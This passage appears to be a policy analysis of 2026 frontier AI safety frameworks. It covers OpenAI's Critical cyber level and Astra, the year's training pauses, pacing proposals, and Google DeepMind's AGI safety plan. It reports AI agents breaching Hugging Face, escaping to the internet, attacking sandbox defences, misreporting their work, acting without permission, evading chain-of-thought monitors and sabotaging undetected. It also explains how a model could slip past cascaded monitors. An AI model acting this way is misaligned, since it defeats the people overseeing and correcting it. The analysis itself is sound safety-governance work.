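| Monitoring of the released model | Monitoring for misuse | Automatic interruption of unauthorised actions by the model itself |

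These were substantial changes. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring increased the compute needed to run the monitored models by roughly 20%. In the company's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other layers, including classifiers and account monitoring, must still catch the remaining one in twelve or so.

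It is harder to say how many of the changes came from the threshold. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI responded by tightening isolation and pausing some training for two weeks. It also extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. These measures did not depend on any model being Critical.

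The finding of 7 August led OpenAI to add monitoring for every other use of Astra with tools and to apply its strictest security requirements to work on Astra. It also shaped the restrictions on the model's release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI saw the new measures as more than a reaction to the breach. That is probably right, but the company would have tightened its research environments that summer even without a Critical level in its framework.

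### Whether OpenAI should have halted

On 7 August, OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and continued the rest. Whether this was consistent with the duty to halt depends on when a model counts as Critical.

If the Critical level applies from the day OpenAI can't rule it out, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra until it had specified its safeguards. The announcement listed isolated test environments, encryption and universal monitoring, and OpenAI could argue that this was specific enough. But the list was fairly general, and the company spent the following weeks working out the detailed requirements.

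If a model counts as Critical only after a formal finding, the halt could not have begun before 1 September, by which time OpenAI believed its safeguards were sufficient. The framework's wording fits this reading better, because OpenAI ties the halt to the capability itself and requires additional safeguards during development for models it only forecasts will become Critical. It therefore seems wrong to accuse OpenAI of a clear breach.

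But this reading makes the halt much weaker. OpenAI had 25 days between suspecting that the model had reached the Critical level and confirming it, in which it could write the specification that would make a halt unnecessary. OpenAI seems to have acted in good faith, since it announced its suspicion a day after forming it. A less scrupulous developer could postpone confirmation until it had finished the specification. A better rule would start the halt as soon as the developer can't rule out the Critical level, and specify which safety tests may continue.

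OpenAI also did not update the framework before a model reached Critical, although it had expected, but not promised, to do so. That expectation was the main reason for thinking that leaving the top level unspecified would be harmless.

### Safeguards written on arrival

Critics can reasonably say that OpenAI set the standard for its highest tier only when a model reached it. The people who decided what was sufficient already had a nearly finished model, and outsiders had no earlier standard to check their decision against. OpenAI published many test results, but it didn't say beforehand what results Astra would need.

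Defenders can reply that the Critical level worked as they had always said it would. OpenAI noticed the capability before release, told the public, delayed parts of the work and strengthened its protections. On 3 September, it released Astra first to a limited set of organisations, with paying users to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Its strongest cyber features stayed with a small group of trusted testers. OpenAI would have had less reason to do any of this if it had treated Astra as another High model.

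Both sides are right about the events, but the defenders' usual excuse for the blank entry, that nobody can specify safeguards for future systems, does not fit this case well. OpenAI's appendix already listed sandboxes, encryption, AI monitors, refusal training and vetted access in April 2025. OpenAI could have written then that a Critical model needs monitoring whenever it uses tools and must pass an alignment test before employees use it. These requirements would have been incomplete, but OpenAI would have had 16 months to build the systems, and outsiders could have held it to the requirements.

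A stronger defence of having no standard is that one written in 2025 might well have had the same gaps as OpenAI's monitoring. Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and major training runs, which it considered the most dangerous. The breach happened during a test, and OpenAI learned where the gaps were only after something went wrong. This is a good reason to revise a standard often, but it does not justify having none, because OpenAI could have corrected a flawed standard in August more easily than it could write a new one.

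### What a cyber threshold says about alignment

The Critical level in cybersecurity measures a skill. Two models with the same ability to break into computers belong at the same level even if one follows its instructions and the other ignores them. In one of OpenAI's own tests, the model with the higher rating behaved better. OpenAI set traps in its hardest hacking tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, tried to do so in 56% of tests without the usual safeguards, while Astra, which it rated Critical, never tried.

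The breach of Hugging Face also came before OpenAI had designated any model Critical. A developer that looked only at the level would have worried least about the models that were behaving worst. OpenAI avoided that mistake with Astra by treating unauthorised action by the model as a separate danger from misuse by customers, so the classification did lead to some work on alignment. But a very capable model that was poor at hacking and good at deceiving its supervisors would have needed much the same work, and no threshold in OpenAI's framework would have required it.

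OpenAI's evidence on Astra's alignment is encouraging but limited. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra attracted about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. However, Astra is also better at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read, and reveals less incriminating information in it. If the flags depended partly on that reasoning, some of the apparent improvement could come from Astra revealing less. Six days after release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

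When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform in tests undetected and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI stressed that this happened mostly because it had told the model to try. That matters, but it means the release's safety depends partly on Astra not trying to evade its monitors without being told to. The monitors were supposed to be the backup in case alignment training failed.

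Containment has similar limits. In a test based on software like that in OpenAI's internal systems, Astra broke 10 of 22 components, compared with one for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says its security doesn't depend on these components, because containers, operating systems and hardened virtual machines surround them. But in the expert tests, Astra also got past the defences of a hardened operating system. The results don't show that it could get through the other layers, but OpenAI may have fewer layers to rely on with each new model.

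### The unpublished rewrite

On 18 August, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework beyond its current version to bring these safeguards together across training and deployment. By early December 2026, it had apparently published no replacement. The Critical entries therefore still contained an instruction to halt but no standard, three months after the company had released a Critical model.

Three other OpenAI documents could be mistaken for the missing one. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) explains how the company's practices fit new laws and leaves the Preparedness Framework as their foundation. In October, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a description of how its models should behave. The company admitted that its current models did not fully reflect the new text, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Its November account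 of risk management describes safeguards from research to public release, but OpenAI presented it as an explanation of its practices, not as a new version of the Preparedness Framework.

The industry-wide limits that Altman and Brockman proposed around the start of December give some idea of what OpenAI might put in a new version of its framework. Under their proposal, developers that passed the first limit would mainly have to show that they could still monitor their models, which OpenAI had found gets harder as models improve. This requirement would be a much more direct way to address the weakness that Astra exposed than a test of hacking skill. But Altman and Brockman proposed to set the limits largely by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements that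 come from step-by-step reasoning.

OpenAI has also arranged for outsiders to examine its monitoring. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will assess alignment and monitoring on the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive AI, will test whether the safeguards would catch a model covertly working against its developers. Their results could help OpenAI write a Critical standard that others can check. For example, the standard could state how often monitors must catch a model that is trying to evade them, and require a halt if they fall short.

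## The training pauses and withheld releases of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each halted some of their work several times in 2026, even without any such standard. Critics complain that frameworks give too little guidance on when a developer must stop, and even less on when it may start again. These pauses allow a test of both complaints.

| Date in 2026 | Developer | What stopped | Stated reason | Did its framework require this? | Condition for resuming | Duration |
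|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI | Employees' access to a model trained for long tasks | Failures that its tests had missed | Not clearly | Unclear; new tests and alignment work followed | Unclear |
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face breach; Astra's possible Critical level | Not clearly | Hardened research environments and wider monitoring | Two weeks |
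| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | The same | Not clearly | Tested safeguards and "more evidence of alignment" | Until 28 August |
| August | Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Improving alignment and security | No | Unclear | Several weeks |
| 20 September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access | Not clearly | Confidence in additional safeguards | 11 days |
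| 28 September | OpenAI | Planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and unauthorised action | Not clearly | None; OpenAI hopes to retrain the same base model | Permanent for this version |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Early training of its next model | Time to protect the weights and improve alignment | No | Satisfaction with its safety and security progress | At least six weeks, to January |
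| 30 November | Anthropic | General release of new advanced models | Letting safeguards keep up with development | No | Unclear | Open-ended |

### What made the companies stop

OpenAI's framework came closest to requiring a stop in August and September. It prescribes a halt when a model is Critical in cybersecurity, and early evidence that Astra might be at that level was one of the company's two reasons for the August pause. But according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*, Altman justified the decision by a much broader commitment to step in when models' capabilities outpace the company's ability to keep them safe. The principle is sensible but includes no measure of capabilities or safety, so an outsider couldn't have used it to tell OpenAI when to stop.

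In September, the argument for a duty to stop was different. OpenAI requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk while a Critical model is in development. If the research model that reached the internet was Critical, one could argue that its safeguards had fallen short and OpenAI had to stop. Readers have to infer this duty from a general requirement.

In two other cases, OpenAI reacted to a model's behavior, which its framework has no threshold for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the July case. Employees had limited access to a model that could work on long tasks, and its persistence gave it more opportunities to do things they didn't want. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to write new tests.

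GPT-6.1 Astra is a more instructive case, because OpenAI had already planned its release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools when this might be unsafe, according to the interview as Mowshowitz quoted it.

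OpenAI acted on a difference that its alignment tests detected but its capability levels don't measure. Altman called this a normal business decision, since the model would not have been good for users. He has a point, because an assistant that misreports its own work is a worse product as well as a less safe one. The case therefore doesn't show what OpenAI would do with a misaligned model that customers liked.

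Anthropic's pauses had even less to do with its framework, which requires delay only in particular competitive situations. The company wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that for several weeks it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, the settings in which models practise tasks. The following month, Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic had also had incidents like OpenAI's, though less severe.

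The November delay, which Amodei described as a precaution, is the best example of a company stopping on its own judgement. Anthropic had raised the safety and security standards it required before training its next generation of models, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, and wanted time to meet the new standards.

### What let them start again

OpenAI's clearest conditions for resuming concerned security. After the Hugging Face breach, it stopped work in research clusters that let its most capable models execute code or use tools with internet access. It then assessed this work piece by piece. In mid-August, staff still had to move a significant amount of it to upgraded environments and were giving priority to safety and alignment research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Someone with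 access to OpenAI's systems could check whether a particular project had moved and whether its new environment met the standard.

The condition for the largest training run was much vaguer. OpenAI planned smaller training runs and evaluations to study the model's behaviour, test its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment. This was a reasonable way to learn, although a model may behave differently after a much larger run. But OpenAI didn't say which results would be good enough to go ahead with the largest run, or which would lead it to cancel. According to its *Path to Astra*, it restarted that run on 28 August, ten days after announcing the hold.

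In September, OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026). To test its defences, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems, and it repaired the weaknesses they found before resuming on 1 October. OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

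That is the most specific finding OpenAI gave for ending any of these pauses, and trying to break the system was a good way to get it. But the standard is modest, because it allows a route that takes some effort to exploit or one that the monitors would detect. OpenAI gave this account on 23 October, three weeks after training had resumed, so outsiders could not object to the standard before OpenAI relied on it.

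On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported several new weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

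OpenAI did become better at stopping. It built a central control that can cut off the output of models in research within 35 seconds of an order, as ITHome reported in November, so individual research projects don't need their own off switch. A pause condition is worth little if staff can't act on it quickly, but the control doesn't help them decide when to restart.

In November, Anthropic said it would extend the delay if it was "not satisfied" with its progress by January, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. It had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. It had also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. These figures show effort, but outsiders can't tell from them how many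 serious flaws remain. For alignment, Anthropic was improving its training data and environments, and assessing significant new algorithms before using them to see whether they would make models less safe or harder to monitor. This work is useful too, but outsiders still don't know from this list what results would satisfy the company.

Nearly all the people who must be satisfied belong to the company. OpenAI wrote in November that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review decisions about whether its protections are enough, under the oversight of a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. In September, OpenAI had said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The guidelines name the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist as approvers, according to Mowshowitz, who would have added the board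 and members of the technical staff. A rule like this could make the conditions for resuming much clearer, but OpenAI was still writing the rule.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with OpenAI's duties to its founding nonprofit, objected that employees had decided how quickly to resume work on the same models after only "partial remediation". It argued that the nonprofit is ultimately responsible for such decisions, because state attorneys general had secured commitments about them when OpenAI restructured. If so, OpenAI's managers cannot legally restart work whenever they like. But the attorneys general would have to enforce those commitments, and the nonprofit is not really independent of OpenAI.

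Florida's attorney general went further and asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its guardrails. That would let someone outside OpenAI decide when a pause ends. The request also covered different complaints, such as selling ChatGPT to children. Mowshowitz was unsure whether the lawsuit had merit. OpenAI replied that it was open to working with states on industry-wide policies.

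### How much the voluntary stops prove

The pauses support the view that developers' judgement can be trusted. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the main drafter of Anthropic's new policy acknowledged that the old one had easily given the impression of "binding ourselves to the mast". Anthropic still stopped some work after removing the old policy's promise, and OpenAI stopped work that its framework didn't clearly require it to stop. Their judgement also covered problems that a list of dangerous capabilities would have missed, such as a new model being less honest than its predecessor.

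Stopping also gave competitors time to gain ground. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Anthropic's shares still rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Share prices move for many reasons, but the rise is some evidence against the fear that investors will punish any company that slows down.

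However, the evidence is mostly about short pauses. OpenAI's training stops lasted days or weeks, and Anthropic announced its delay with a provisional end date. We also hear mainly about the times companies stopped. Nobody outside the companies has a list of the times staff raised a concern and the work continued, so we can't infer from eight stops how reliable the companies' judgement is.

Many of the stops also came after something had gone wrong. Engineers in most industries learn this way, but the approach depends on early accidents being small. Amodei (2026) warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a group of agents as misaligned as the ones that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could have caused catastrophic damage.

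The critics' complaint is therefore stronger for resuming than for stopping. It's useful to let a company stop for reasons nobody anticipated, and a strict list of triggers might discourage that. There is much less reason to leave the conditions for restarting undefined, because when a pause begins, the developer knows which model it has stopped and what worried it. It could publish the result it needs before resuming and ask an outside evaluator to confirm that result. For a security fault, the developer could often write such a condition within days. For alignment, it might have to admit that it doesn't know what evidence would be enough, which would be a good reason for a longer pause.

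### Governing the pace of development

Amodei's September essay was about a problem that even well-run pauses would not solve. He argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He wanted companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up.

He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or about acting in the world. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. By 2026, models really did misbehave, and researchers could learn a great deal from them. He believed that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time to advance alignment.

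Anthropic's delay doesn't come close to the slowdown that Amodei said would help. If the company is improving its models about twice as fast as before, as METR estimated, it now makes what used to be a year of progress in 26 weeks. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks, that would take 32 weeks, which is still about 1.6 times as fast as before. The delay may be well worth having for the security work alone.

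Amodei's plan began with embedded evaluators, outsiders with ongoing, employee-like access to a company who would check its safety practices and training processes. Anthropic committed to this immediately. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones. According to 24 Chasa's *Развитието на най-мощните модели с изкуствен интелект трябва да се забави*, he listed possible levels of international agreement, from banning clearly dangerous uses to limiting the speed of self-improvement. A general slowdown or pause was the hardest, and he doubted it could happen soon because countries would struggle to verify it and some might cheat.

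Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the proposal, and Altman promised to admit evaluators too. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's *Global Times* described the plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, as Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. This opposition was a serious obstacle because Amodei had warned that some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support. The companies did what they could without that support, and by late September Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a joint standards body for early 2027.

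In his November essay, Amodei turned the plan into five principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and a separate principle on pacing the frontier. He wanted the law to block developers from training or deploying models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", as WPXI quoted him. This is very close to the promise Anthropic dropped in February because it did not want to be bound alone. Amodei evidently still thinks a duty to stop is a good rule when it binds everyone.

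The speed limit is a newer idea. A capability threshold applies to one model at a time, so a developer can properly assess every model and still produce them so fast that its staff understand each one less well than the last. A strict threshold also limits speed, because the developer has to wait there until its safeguards are ready, but only if there is another threshold ahead. Anthropic has passed its last one, and OpenAI has passed its last one in cybersecurity. By calling for separate limits on speed, Amodei in effect admits that the frameworks, including his own company's, don't control it.

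Anthropic has started trying such a limit. It will wait 14 days before using a newly trained AI to research future models, Scripps News reported. Suppose a developer trains a new model every 12 weeks and uses each one to build the next. A two-week wait makes the cycle 14 weeks, which slows the production of models by about 14%. If AI later shortens training to four weeks, the same wait makes the cycle six weeks and slows production by a third. A fixed wait therefore has more effect as self-improvement speeds up, as a speed limit should. But it doesn't limit how much more capable each model is than the last, and researchers can keep using the old model while they wait.

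Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap also includes a goal to produce a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, another sign that the company considers its existing policy on pace incomplete. Anthropic could easily meet this goal with a framework that doesn't limit anyone. In April, it counted an earlier goal, to launch ambitious security projects, as achieved once it had launched them, and replaced it with more detailed goals for the projects. According to GovAI, Anthropic says that falling short of its goals would "reflect poorly" on it.

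In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz thought Amodei had left out a more basic explanation of why he believes developers can build AI safely, and why he would realise in time if he were wrong. Amodei promises to stop in that case, but the trigger for this pause, the most important one, is no more definite than the triggers for the smaller ones.

Embedded evaluators could help, because they might notice warning signs even if the company's leaders didn't want to. Amodei's definition of pacing includes having outside evaluators confirm that a company has taken enough time to align and protect its models, a check the year's restarts lacked. He also wanted evaluators to be free to publish their main findings without the company editing them. But Mowshowitz reported that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had given evaluators the same full access as employees, partly to protect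 trade secrets. Anthropic will have a chance to do better in January, when it must decide whether it has made enough progress to begin training its next model.

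## Google DeepMind's framework and its technical plan for AGI safety

A common reply to complaints like Mowshowitz's is that a framework only has to govern decisions, and that developers explain how they will achieve alignment in their research plans. Google DeepMind is a good test of this reply because it publishes both. Besides its Frontier Safety Framework, it has a long technical paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of intellectual work. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company intends to build AGI without severe harm to humanity. Its thirty authors include Shane Legg, one of the company's founders.

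Together, the two documents could come close to an end-to-end safety plan if the paper contained a workable method and the framework required development to wait for that method.

### The levels in the Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind sets a critical capability level by identifying the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and the minimum abilities the model would need. Since April 2026, it has also had two tracked levels, for harm that would be significant but not severe.

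| Level | What the model can do | Minimum security recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction, tracked | Help people with low or medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant harm | None specified |
| Weapons of mass destruction, critical | Help the same people enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
| Cyberattack, critical | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
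| Harmful manipulation, critical (exploratory) | Systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour where the stakes are high | Level 2+ |
| Stealth and situational awareness, tracked | Understand its surroundings and get around basic oversight well enough that it might significantly undermine human control | None specified |
| AI research, critical (two levels) | Substantially accelerate AI progress; fully automate any team working on AI capabilities | Level 3; Level 4 |

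The security numbers refer to RAND's scale, except Level 2+, which the company added to provide extra protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Google DeepMind covers manipulation, which OpenAI dropped from its framework in 2025. It also names all five critical levels "level 1" without defining a level 2 for any of them, so its framework, like others, has no defined level above the top tier.

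Google DeepMind may accept weaker security than it recommends. It can decide that existing protection is adequate because it matches other developers' protection of similar models, or that the benefits of publishing a model's weights outweigh the risks. It reasons that stronger security does little for society unless the whole industry adopts it. This is fair for a model no more dangerous than those already available, but it lets the rest of the industry set the standard for security.

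### Models that might deceive their overseers

Google DeepMind (2025) first addressed deceptive alignment in version 2.0 of the framework, in February 2025. A deceptively aligned model has aims that its developers did not intend but behaves well so that they won't correct it. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced version 3.0 that September. In that version, the company described two levels of "instrumental reasoning", the ability to work out which steps would serve a goal.

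A model at the first level could get around basic oversight. For this level, Google DeepMind suggested an automated monitor that would read the model's chain of thought during high-stakes work inside the company. A model at the second level would be stealthy enough that the company could not rule out a serious loss of control even while monitoring its outputs and reasoning. The framework listed the safeguards for this level as "Future work", with a note that research was under way.

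In version 3.1, Google DeepMind kept the first level almost word for word as the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, but made firmer commitments. Version 3.0 called the whole section illustrative and said only that monitoring "may be applied". The company now says it will periodically assess the risk from a model at this level, including from internal use, and add safeguards if it finds the risk unacceptable.

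Google DeepMind has since removed the second level. Its list of changes mentions merging the misalignment section with the one on AI research, but not this removal. Version 3.0 made clear that the company expected its main safeguard to stop working at some stage and had nothing ready for that stage, and removing the level did not reduce this problem.

In the framework's defense, both levels were exploratory, and it still covers severe misalignment through its critical levels for AI research. At those levels, Google DeepMind must write a safety case before releasing a model or using it for high-risk internal work. But a model could become very good at evading monitors without being able to replace a research team. Google DeepMind would then assess it under the same tracked level as a model that could only fool basic oversight, and would not have to write a safety case.

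Before releasing Gemini 4 Argon in autumn 2026, the company could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was approaching the stealth level. Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes this finding from the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) and adds that Argon can often defeat chain-of-thought monitoring when motivated to do so. Evading the monitor makes Argon worse at hard tasks, which is a real protection because serious sabotage would probably be hard. Still, version 3.1 does not require the company to consider whether Argon is close to the level marked "Future work", as version 3.0 would have.

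### What the technical paper assumes

Shah and colleagues state their assumptions openly, which makes their plan easier to criticise than most. They expect developers to reach AGI by continuing with current methods, in which models learn from data using large amounts of computing power, and they see no fundamental obstacle that would stop such systems at human level. They are very uncertain about timing but consider powerful AI by 2030 plausible, so they want "anytime" safety measures, which a company could quickly add to its existing training process. They passed over some approaches that might offer stronger theoretical guarantees because those might not be ready in time.

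They also think it plausible that automated research will speed up AI progress, which will in turn speed up the research. But they assume that progress will be approximately continuous, meaning that general capabilities should not make large, sudden jumps if developers increase computing power and research effort gradually. A company can then test its safety methods on each generation of models and correct them before the next. The authors accept that they would very probably have missed some major problem if a single step led from chatbots to a system that made all human labour obsolete.

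The assumptions of continuity and acceleration are compatible, because progress can come in small steps that follow one another more and more quickly. But acceleration makes continuity less useful, since a company might see a problem emerge gradually over four generations of models and still fail to solve it if all four arrive within a year. METR estimates that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace, so this is already a concern. Google DeepMind responds that AI may have to take on more of the safety work, which means its plan depends more on AI assistance as progress speeds up.

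### How far the plan extends

The plan uses "Exceptional AGI" as its example. This is the fourth level on a scale that Google DeepMind researchers, including some of the paper's authors, proposed in 2023. Such a system would perform at least as well as the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The plan leaves new risks from superintelligence and goal drift (changes in a system's aims over time) to future work. The authors argue that developers can plan for the next several increases in scale and leave more powerful systems until later, because continuity in AI progress should give them warning.

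Google DeepMind's technical plan does not explain how to reach superintelligence safely. It acknowledges this limit, describing itself as a research agenda and "a roadmap rather than a solution". The plan is still relevant to systems more capable than people, because it covers AI that would exceed most of its overseers, and the first method it proposes is designed for that situation.

The paper covers misuse and misalignment. It defines a misaligned system as one that knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, using "knowingly" broadly enough to include biases learned in training. It excludes honest mistakes, which ordinary safety engineering should greatly reduce, and harms that arise from the interaction of many people and AI systems. It also leaves out governance, though it describes governance as at least as important.

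### Oversight with help from AI

To train a model to behave well, a developer has to be able to tell good behaviour from bad. This becomes difficult once the model knows more than the people judging it. The plan gives the example of a person trying to assess a move by AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's champion Go program. It aims for "amplified oversight", which would judge an output as well as a person could if they understood all of the system's reasons for producing it and had unlimited time to reflect.

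One proposed method is debate, in which two copies of a model try to show a human judge the flaws in each other's answers. Suppose one copy writes a 3,000-line program with a security hole in a single line. The judge would probably miss it. If the other copy identifies the line and explains the attack, the judge only has to check that explanation, and the developer can penalise the first copy. If the explanation is also too hard to follow, the copies can argue about smaller and smaller parts of it until they reach a question that a person can answer.

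The method works only if hard questions can be broken down into easy ones, which Shah and colleagues call a hypothesis. This is much more plausible for a security hole than for a ten-year economic plan, whose faults might be spread across hundreds of reasonable-looking judgements. Shah and colleagues also worry that people may be systematically biased even on simple questions. They suggest modelling those biases and correcting for them, but somebody would have to know the right answers independently.

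Training could also give the two copies the same unwanted aim, and neither would then have an obvious reason to expose it. Rewarding each copy for finding the other's mistakes should help, but developers would have to show that this reward is strong enough to make a copy expose an aim it shares.

Developers already use AI to examine AI at scale. Google monitors Argon's reasoning and actions this way, and OpenAI monitors all tool use by its most capable models. These systems are useful, but they mostly look for misconduct that a person would recognise if it were pointed out, so they are weaker evidence that amplified oversight will work where people can't recognise misconduct even with an explanation.

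Once a developer has good judgements, it still has to train the model on them, though this looks easier than obtaining reliable judgements. Google DeepMind's technical plan suggests that existing reinforcement learning may be enough. It also suggests that written criticism could give the model more information than a score, and that the model's internal workings could help developers target the correction.

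### Training that generalises

A model that behaves well in every training situation may still behave badly in a new one. Google DeepMind's remedy, "robust training", is to widen the range of training situations and concentrate on those that cause failures. Developers can look for cases where the model is uncertain, run automated searches for inputs that make it misbehave, and continue training after release as new problems appear.

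These techniques can fix failures that developers find. According to Mowshowitz, Argon makes up facts less than a third as often as an earlier Gemini model, and its resistance to prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads) may be the best of any current model. But the technical plan concedes that developers do not know how to show that no important situation is missing.

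Deception makes this harder because training may be unable to distinguish a model whose goal is to do what its developers intend from one whose goal is to appear to do so whenever they might be watching. Developers reward what they observe, so both models receive the same reward throughout training. More supervised examples would not distinguish them unless the second model mistook some of those examples for unobserved situations.

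Such examples are becoming harder to create. Argon recognises tests much more often than earlier Gemini models did, and Mowshowitz found mixed evidence on whether this affects its behaviour. He quotes a passage in which Argon rejects a way of cheating because it would become a "famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". The model behaved well, but its stated reason depended on somebody finding out. One passage proves little about Argon's aims in general, but it does show why good test results are not enough to establish that training has generalised.

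Shah and colleagues also suggest design choices that could make a model safer but somewhat less useful. A developer can train a model to report what it is doing and to check with the user before important, irreversible actions. The developer can also limit how freely the model experiments during training, which makes it less likely to find ways to earn rewards without doing the task, but it may also miss creative solutions. Developers can do these things today, but customers may prefer a competitor's model that works without interruption. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-6.1 Astra went ahead with tasks without asking permission, which suggests that newer models will not necessarily be better at checking with users.

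### Containing a model if training fails

Google DeepMind expects training to leave some gaps, so its plan adds a second line of defence, often called AI control. The company would treat the model like an employee it doesn't trust. It would give the model access only to what its task requires, log its actions, and use other systems to watch for anything suspicious.

A cheap monitor would check every action and pass doubtful cases to a more capable and expensive one. Suppose a model takes a million actions a day, 100 of them harmful, and the cheap monitor refers 20,000, including 90 of the harmful ones. If the expensive monitor recognises nine in ten of these, it stops 81 and 19 get through. The company pays for careful review of only 2% of the actions. But these figures apply only if the model isn't trying to look harmless. If it learns what the cheap monitor overlooks, it can keep its worst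 actions out of the 20,000, and improving the expensive monitor won't help catch them.

According to Mowshowitz's account of the Argon report, Google DeepMind calls chain-of-thought monitoring one of its most effective techniques and has a dedicated team to respond to alerts. The company avoids using the monitors' results directly in training, since this could teach a model to hide bad reasoning instead of giving it up. Shah and colleagues recommended this restraint in 2025, so at least one part of the agenda has become company practice.

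The plan also calls for developers to run control evaluations, in which testers train or instruct a model to attempt harm and see how far it gets. OpenAI ran tests of this kind on Astra and found that the model could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. Control is the best-established part of the plan because developers can build it and measure its failures, but those measurements also indicate that it may not keep working.

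### Interpretability

An aligned model and a misaligned one that behave identically in training might still differ internally. Shah and colleagues hope that interpretability will expose a misaligned system that passes every behavioural test. They also hope to use it to check whether a model's explanation of an answer matches the reasoning that produced it. Overseers in a debate could use the same information.

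In April 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that interpretability had not yet made any of these uses possible and still needed investment in basic science. It considered a safety argument based on fully understanding a model very distant. According to Mowshowitz, Google's safeguards on Argon now include what it calls introspection probes. These presumably detect signs of a particular kind of request or behaviour in the model's internal activity. If so, they are a practical use of interpretability, but detecting a known pattern is much easier than showing that a model has no hidden aim.

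Anthropic's planned alignment assessments also rely on interpretability. For now, interpretability can add to the evidence that a model is unsafe, but researchers only hope it will be able to show that a model is safe. Hubinger wanted an understanding-based evaluation for that purpose in 2023, and neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind has announced one.

### AI systems that do alignment research

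The three companies differ in how much they depend on AI to solve the remaining problems. Shah and colleagues treat automation as a way to accelerate alignment research and contrast this with OpenAI, which made automating that research its main aim. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence. It disbanded the team in May 2024. OpenAI now aims to build a general automated AI researcher by March 2028. Such a system could work on alignment or on making models more capable.

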